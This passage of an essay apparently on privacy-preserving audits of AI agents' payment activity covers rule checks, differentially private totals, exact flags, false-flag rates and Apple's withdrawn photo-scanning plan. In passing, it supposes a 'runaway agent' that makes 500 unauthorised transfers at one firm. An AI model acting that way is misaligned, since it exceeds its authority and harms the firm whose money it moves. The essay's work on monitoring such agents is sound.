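
### The design, step by step

At the payment service, a hybrid design could work like this:

1. Check: code running on the curator's own machines compares each of the month's 1,000,000 actions with the rules, such as "every transfer needs a recorded approval". Nothing leaves those machines.
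2. Totals: the curator answers the auditor's statistical questions with differentially private noise, using a total of ε = 1 for the month.
3. Flag: for each suspected violation, the curator sends a reviewer a random case number, the rule concerned and a few facts about what went wrong. The flag leaves out names, amounts and account numbers.
4. Disclosure: if the reviewer confirms the violation, the curator releases the transaction number, the parties and the chain of instructions to whoever has to act, such as the firm that lost the money, its bank and any authority entitled to an incident report. If the reviewer dismisses the flag, the curator releases nothing more.

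Tools for the first step already exist for some kinds of rules. In *AudAgent*, Zheng, Chen and Hu describe software that monitors what an AI agent does with personal data. Several language models read the agent's privacy policy and vote on how to turn it into rules that a machine can check. A program on the user's device then checks each data transfer against those rules as it happens, and can block it. Rules about payments would often be easier to write, because "no recorded approval" needs less interpretation than a privacy policy.

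If the unauthorised transfer breaks a rule that the code can check, this design identifies it every time, which no differentially private alarm at ε = 1 could do.

### What remains of the privacy guarantee

The flags are not differentially private. Adding the bad transfer to a clean log produces a flag that would otherwise never appear, which differential privacy rules out for any finite ε. The system as a whole still has a narrower privacy guarantee.

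Let F(x) be the flags from log x, including anything the curator discloses after a confirmation, and let M(x) be the noisy totals. Take any two logs x and x′ that differ in the contents of one action and produce the same flags. Then for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[(F(x), M(x)) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[(F(x′), M(x′)) ∈ S].

The proof is that the flags are identical for both logs, so only the totals can help anyone tell the logs apart. The totals are ε-differentially private.

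A payment that passes every rule therefore keeps its full protection, because swapping it for another payment that passes leaves the flags unchanged. The inequality also protects any details a flag leaves out. If the flag on the bad transfer doesn't give the amount, the amount stays protected until the reviewer confirms the violation. The guarantee sets no limit for two logs with different flags.

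Combining noisy totals with exact flags is close to protected differential privacy, except that it protects every record the code did not flag, even if that record is a violation. For the guarantee to hold, the reviewer must decide what to request using only the flags, the totals and information from outside the log. If the curator attaches the firm's other payments to a case as background, those payments lose their protection too.

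In *Formal Privacy Guarantees with Invariant Statistics*, Cho and Awan (2024) provide a general framework for releases that mix noisy and exact information. Their main example is the 2020 US census, which added noise to most counts but published state populations exactly. Cho and Awan treat two datasets as neighbours only if both agree with the exact figures.

Sometimes any two such datasets differ in at least two records. Suppose the payment service also publishes the exact number of payments and the exact number of refunds. Changing one payment into a refund would contradict both figures, so a consistent alternative log must also change a refund into a payment. The logs then differ in two records, and the guarantee weakens from ε to 2ε. At an advertised ε of 1, the noisy totals could multiply an observer's odds by up to 7.4 instead of 2.7. Cho and Awan found that the census's effective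 guarantees were also weaker than advertised.

### What flags and totals reveal together

An exact flag reveals information about one record. Differential privacy protects each record even from an observer who knows all the others, so knowing the flag doesn't weaken the protection that the totals give to other records. An observer can still combine the flag with the totals to infer things that neither would reveal alone.

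Suppose the flag omits the amount of the bad transfer, and the auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that it was over $40,000. A noisy count of transfers over $40,000 with ε = 1 could raise that probability to at most 73%. Without the flag, the auditor would not have known there was a particular transfer to ask about.

Flags cause more privacy problems when a rule depends on several records. Suppose a rule caps each firm's spending at $200,000 a month, and the curator flags the payment that crosses the cap and reports its amount as $3,000. The firm's earlier payments that month must then add up to between $197,000 and $200,000. A competitor who knows all but one of them can work out the remaining one to within $3,000, although they were all compliant. The guarantee doesn't cover these payments, because changing one could change the flag. Leaving the amount out of the flag would help here.

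The auditor can also save some of the privacy budget by skipping the noisy count of unapproved transfers, which adds little if the auditor will learn the exact number of confirmed cases. That budget is better spent on measuring conduct that breaks no rule but may point to weak controls, such as how often agents pay suppliers on the day they first appear.

### How little a flag can say

A reviewer needs enough information to recognise a real violation, but each additional detail may identify someone. Xu and colleagues measured this trade-off in their November 2026 benchmark of exported agent records. Redacting names and numbers by pattern left customers easy to identify and removed evidence needed to fix the fault.

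Of the 240 executions, 210 contained planted faults. A diagnostic program read the exported record and proposed a repair, then other software applied the repair, reran the workflow and checked the output. In one case, a customer's request should have returned 64 records belonging to that customer, but the workflow returned 16 belonging to another customer. Redaction had blanked both customers' identifiers, so the diagnostic program could not detect that they differed and left the error in place.

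The fix was to make the comparison before exporting. The exporter reported a "comparison fact", in this case that none of the records belonged to the customer who had asked for them. The program could then correct the filter without knowing who either customer was.

| Exported record | Correct output, out of 210 faults | Customer uniquely identified, out of 240 executions |
|---|---|---|
| Complete record | 210 | 65 |
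| Redaction by pattern | 140 | 225 |
| Comparison facts | 210 | 0 |
| Pseudonyms that change with each execution | 210 | 0 |

The complete record contained the right customer's identity in all 240 cases. It looks safer than redaction here only because it also exposed other customers, which often left the attacker with several equally good candidates. The zeros apply to the two identifier-matching attacks that Xu and colleagues tried, which searched for known formats.

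Comparison facts did not stop the attack that uses row counts, but removing seven counters from the export did. With those counters removed, the program still produced the correct output for all 210 faults.

The diagnostic program and the comparison facts used the same vocabulary, which made the task easier. Xu and colleagues therefore tried a separately written program on 42 other faults. It succeeded on 39 with comparison facts, 42 with pseudonyms and 28 with redaction. They had decided in advance to accept at most two losses compared with the complete record, so comparison facts, with three, narrowly failed. In two of those losses, the export left out a setting that the program needed. Pseudonyms avoided all three losses, but in one of the three workflows they made it easier to link records about the same customer.

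For the bad transfer, a flag could include the facts that the log contains no approval, the recipient's account does not match the invoice, and the firm has never paid this account before. It should not include the fact that this was the firm's 137th payment of the month. The benchmark used synthetic workflows with a small set of possible repairs, so a reviewer of real payments will probably need to request further details more often than these results suggest.

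### Learning what normal activity looks like

Rules catch only the violations their writers anticipated. If a thief changes a supplier's bank details, an approved payment to that supplier may break no rule. The curator could instead use differential privacy to train a model of normal activity on past logs, and then score each new action exactly.

The idea comes from *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy* (Du, Jia and Song, 2019). At each step of training, the method limits how much any one example can change the model and adds random noise. This keeps the model from memorising rare examples. If last year's log contained a few thefts, the model is less likely to learn them as normal, so a similar theft this year should stand out.

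Privacy noise can improve detection here. The limits on private alarms don't apply because the new action is outside the protected data. Du and colleagues say that this action gets no privacy protection.

They first tested it on images of handwritten digits with some letters mixed in. When letters made up 10% of the training images, adding a fairly large amount of noise raised a standard detection score, on which 100 is perfect, from 72 to 97. When letters made up only 0.1%, the same amount of noise lowered the score from 99.9 to 90. A payment log with one bad transfer in a million would have little contamination for the noise to counteract, so the reason to use this method there would be privacy rather than better detection.

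The second test used system logs from 203 machines, grouped into sessions. The existing detector, DeepLog, learns to predict the next type of log entry and flags a session when the actual entry is not among its top predictions. At its best published setting, DeepLog missed 619 abnormal sessions and falsely flagged 833 normal ones. With privacy noise, it missed 383 of 16,838 abnormal sessions and falsely flagged 762 of 553,366 normal ones.

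These are among the best results from a range of noise levels and thresholds, so they may somewhat overstate performance. It is also unclear why the noise helped. Du and colleagues say it stopped the model from memorising outliers, but the training data for this test contained only normal sessions. The noise may instead have made the model less confident in general.

About 3% of the test sessions were abnormal, so 96% of the flags were correct. The same error rate in the payment log would produce about 1,400 false flags for one bad transfer.

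Later tests gave mixed results. *Differential Privacy for Anomaly Detection* (2024) tested two standard detectors on three datasets. Isolation forest lost accuracy even with weak privacy, while a detector that compares each record with its nearest neighbours was less affected. *ALTBI* (2024) reports that private training had little effect on its detector's average performance across 20 datasets, though with an ε of up to 10. *DP-FlogTinyLLM* (2026) applies private training across several organisations, which each train a small language model on their own logs. A trusted server combines the updates and adds noise. The privacy guarantee covers a single sequence of log entries, not a whole organisation.

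The curator may also want an outside company to handle detection. That company shouldn't see the raw log, but the curator doesn't yet know which records are normal enough to need protection. *DPOAD* (Mohammady, Wang and colleagues, 2022) solves this in two phases. The curator first sends noisy counts, which the company uses to estimate what normal data looks like. The curator then uses that estimate to add noise that hides typical records but leaves unusual ones visible.

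In their tests, this improved detection over ordinary Laplace noise by as much as 600% on some data. However, the privacy guarantee is looser and can fail for a share γ of randomly drawn pairs of neighbouring datasets. They suggest a γ of about 0.2. They argue that frequently seen records remain fully protected, but an unusual honest payment might not be.

### Sending the flag to the firm instead

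A flag reveals much less if only the firm whose action it concerns receives it. *Joint differential privacy* is designed for such cases. *Scalable and Jointly Differentially Private Packing* (2019) explains that this definition lets each participant's result depend on their own data without any noise, as long as everyone else's results barely depend on that data.

The billboard lemma gives a simple way to achieve this. *Privacy and Truthful Equilibrium Selection for Aggregative Games* (2014) describes a differentially private signal that everyone can see, as if on a public billboard. Computing each participant's result from only that signal and the participant's own data is enough to satisfy the definition.

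For the payment service, the billboard would hold a model of normal payments, trained with firm-level privacy. Each firm would use the model to score its own 100 or so actions. The firm with the bad transfer could get an exact flag. The other 9,999 firms would learn almost nothing about that firm, even if they pooled everything they received. *Private Matchings and Allocations* (2013) points out that this approach also removes the need for a secure channel to send each participant its result.

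This combination is probably the best option for a firm that wants its money back. It does not help an auditor who suspects the firm itself, and if a firm ignores its flags, the auditor learns nothing new. The service could require firms to report serious flags, but it would then have to trust them to do so.

### What false flags cost

Suppose the curator's check always catches the bad transfer but wrongly flags 0.1% of compliant actions. In a log of 1,000,000 actions with one real violation, it would produce about 1,000 false flags, so a flagged action would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the bad transfer. The false flags would affect about 950 of the 10,000 firms. For half the flags to be correct, the check could wrongly flag only one compliant action in a million.

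A second check on the curator's machines can greatly reduce the number of false flags sent to the reviewer. Suppose it examines only the flagged actions, and passes on 1% of the compliant ones and the bad transfer 95% of the time. About 10 false flags then reach the reviewer, and a flag the reviewer sees is correct about 9% of the time.

The two checks must make different mistakes. If a software fault has deleted 500 approval records, a second check that looks for the same records will repeat all 500 errors. Even if it reduces the other 500 false flags to 5, the reviewer still gets 505 false flags. Checking whether the payment is listed as expected in the firm's accounting system would be better than running similar code on the same log.

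Reviewers make mistakes as well. The last column below assumes that a reviewer wrongly confirms 1% of the compliant payments they examine.

| Checks before the reviewer | Compliant actions flagged each month | Chance that the bad transfer reaches the reviewer | Compliant payments wrongly confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,000 | 100% | 10 a month |
| Two, with independent errors | 10 | 95% | About one a year |
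| Two, sharing half their errors | 505 | 95% | 5 a month |

Even the worst of these exposes far fewer firms than reading a random 1% of the log, which would probably miss the transfer. If flags contain only comparison facts, the reviewer may be able to dismiss many of them without learning which firms were involved.

### Apple's plan to scan photos

In August 2021 Apple announced a system with a similar structure, to find known images of child sexual abuse among photos that people uploaded to its iCloud service. Apple (2021) described how it would work:

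1. The phone computes a fingerprint of each photo, which should survive cropping and resizing, and compares it with an encrypted database of fingerprints of known images. The phone cannot learn the result.
2. It uploads an encrypted "safety voucher" with each photo.
3. Apple's servers can open the vouchers of matching photos only after the account passes a threshold, which Apple expected to set at 30 matches. They can never open the others.
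4. A second, independent fingerprint check screens out images altered to cause a false match. Human reviewers then look at low-resolution copies before closing the account and reporting the user.

The threshold relied on cryptography rather than on a promise by Apple. Pinkas (2021) explains in *A Review of the Cryptography Behind the Apple PSI System* that each matching photo would give the server one share of a secret key. In the standard method of splitting a key, the key and its shares are all points on the same curve. Just as two points determine a straight line, 30 points determine a more complicated curve, and therefore the key. With only 29 points, the key could still have any value, so no amount of computing power can recover it.

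Apple also wanted to hide the number of matches in any account below the threshold, so the phone would replace some real vouchers with dummies that looked like matches. A server that saw 12 apparent matches could not tell how many were real. These dummies resemble the noise in differential privacy, but the system was not differentially private, because one more matching photo could reveal all the earlier ones.

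### Why a threshold of 30 cannot catch one transfer

Apple chose the threshold to prevent false accusations. It had found three false matches in a test of 100 million photos, but cautiously assumed a rate of one in a million. It wanted the chance of wrongly flagging any given account to be less than one in a trillion. With a threshold of one match, a person with 10,000 photos would have about a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged. Raising the threshold to 30 would meet Apple's target even for a library of five million photos, if the errors are independent.

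The payment service could apply a threshold to each firm in the same way. With a 0.1% error rate and 100 actions per firm, requiring two flags would reduce the number of wrongly exposed firms from about 950 to 46, and requiring three would reduce it to one or two. But any threshold above one would also hide the single bad transfer. To find it, the service would have to expose firms after a single flag, which removes the protection.

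Apple could accept this because it was looking for collections of images, and its system deliberately took no action on accounts with only a few matches. The runaway agent is a similar case. Its 500 bad transfers at one firm would exceed any reasonable threshold, while the faulty update, with one overpayment at each of 500 firms, would stay below it. Firm-level differential privacy reveals the update but hides the runaway agent, so a service could sensibly use both methods. Neither would find the lone transfer, which requires extra evidence from several different checks on the same action.

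### Why Apple withdrew

Pinkas, a cryptographer who had studied such systems for years, thought Apple's plan struck an excellent balance between privacy and usefulness. Many security experts disagreed. In *Bugs in our Pockets*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) argued that scanning on people's own devices can fail, be evaded or be abused. The digital-rights group EFF called the plan a backdoor to more surveillance and censorship.

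Apple had anticipated some of this. It said it would use only fingerprints submitted independently by child-safety organisations in at least two countries, and would refuse any request to add other material. It also said an auditor could confirm how it had built the database. But Fortune (2021) reported in September, when Apple delayed the launch, that the promise of an auditor had not satisfied critics, who warned of "broader abuses".

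Apple dropped the plan in December 2022 (CNN, *Apple abandons controversial plan to check iOS devices and iCloud photos*, 2022). Pitz's *Apple begründet Aus für automatischen Foto-Scan* reproduces in full an August 2023 letter in which the company explained its reasons to a child-safety group. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, wrote that scanning for one kind of content opens the door to bulk surveillance. He asked how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured such a tool to look for political activity or to help religious persecution. He added that scanning on other platforms had harmed innocent people who had shared ordinary pictures of their babies.

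In the letter, Apple ended up making its critics' argument, without saying that the cryptography was broken. Cryptography could control what the system revealed for a given list of images, but not who would control the list in future.

The payment service has an easier case in one respect, because it already holds the log and isn't searching anybody's phone. But its rules would be easier to widen, because they don't need an outside organisation to supply a list. A government could ask it to flag donations to a political group, and the code could do that as easily as it flags a missing approval.

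### Limits on changing the rules

The service could adopt Apple's requirement for independent approval by letting a rule take effect only if both the auditor and a body representing the firms agree to it. Apple also planned to publish a short code computed from the database, which would change if anybody altered the contents. The service could publish such a code for its rules, so that each firm could check that the curator applied the same rules to every firm. *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) studies how the public could verify systems that match private content against a secret list. Payment rules are simpler to verify because most of them could be public.

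Noisy totals can also help firms evaluate a rule before the service adopts it. The curator could run the rule on last month's log and publish a noisy count of the actions it would have flagged. If a proposal to lower the limit for a second approval raised that count from 40 to 6,000, the firms would see how much protection they would lose. The service could also set a maximum number of flags per month and require a new approval before sending more.

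### Records of who looked

The remaining guarantee assumes that the reviewer sees only the flags and what the curator discloses after confirming them. It no longer holds if the reviewer can browse the raw log. Each time someone opens a record in the log, the curator should therefore note who they were, what they saw and which flag justified it. Someone other than the reviewer or the payment service should keep these access records, since both might have reason to alter them. The access records also need protection, because they show which firms are under suspicion.

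Access records can't show that the curator flagged everything it should have, because the service could have deleted the bad transfer from its log before the check ran. To guard against this, the service can give the auditor a cryptographic commitment to each day's log, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but makes later changes detectable. Cryptographers have also built systems that prove a noisy count came from the committed data, and the proofs take well under a millisecond to check. But the commitment won't include an action that the service never logged, so the auditor still needs an outside source, such as the bank's records.

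### The right to contest a flag

The reviewer would wrongly confirm about one compliant payment a year with two independent checks, compared with about 120 with one check. Somebody may lose a job or a contract over each wrong confirmation, so the people affected need a way to object.

The service should tell the firm and the person responsible about a flag as soon as doing so would not help a thief hide the money. They need to see the rule, the facts that triggered it and the evidence behind those facts, because a bookkeeper can't rebut "no approval on record" without knowing where the software looked. Someone other than the original reviewer should decide any dispute. In the EU, data protection law gives people a right to contest certain decisions made solely by automated means. A reviewer who approves every flag without investigating would add very little to an automated decision.

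Until then, the service should take only reversible steps. Holding a payment for a few hours harms an innocent firm much less than closing its account, though even a short hold can reveal to the supplier that something looked wrong.

The outcomes also measure how well the checks work. If reviewers dismiss 990 of 1,000 flags and firms overturn most of the remaining 10 on appeal, the service can see that its first check needs fixing, and the auditor can see it from the totals. Fixing the check helps future firms more than the ones already flagged. After a successful appeal, the service can delete the case file and correct the bookkeeper's record, but the reviewer will still know that the firm paid an addiction clinic.
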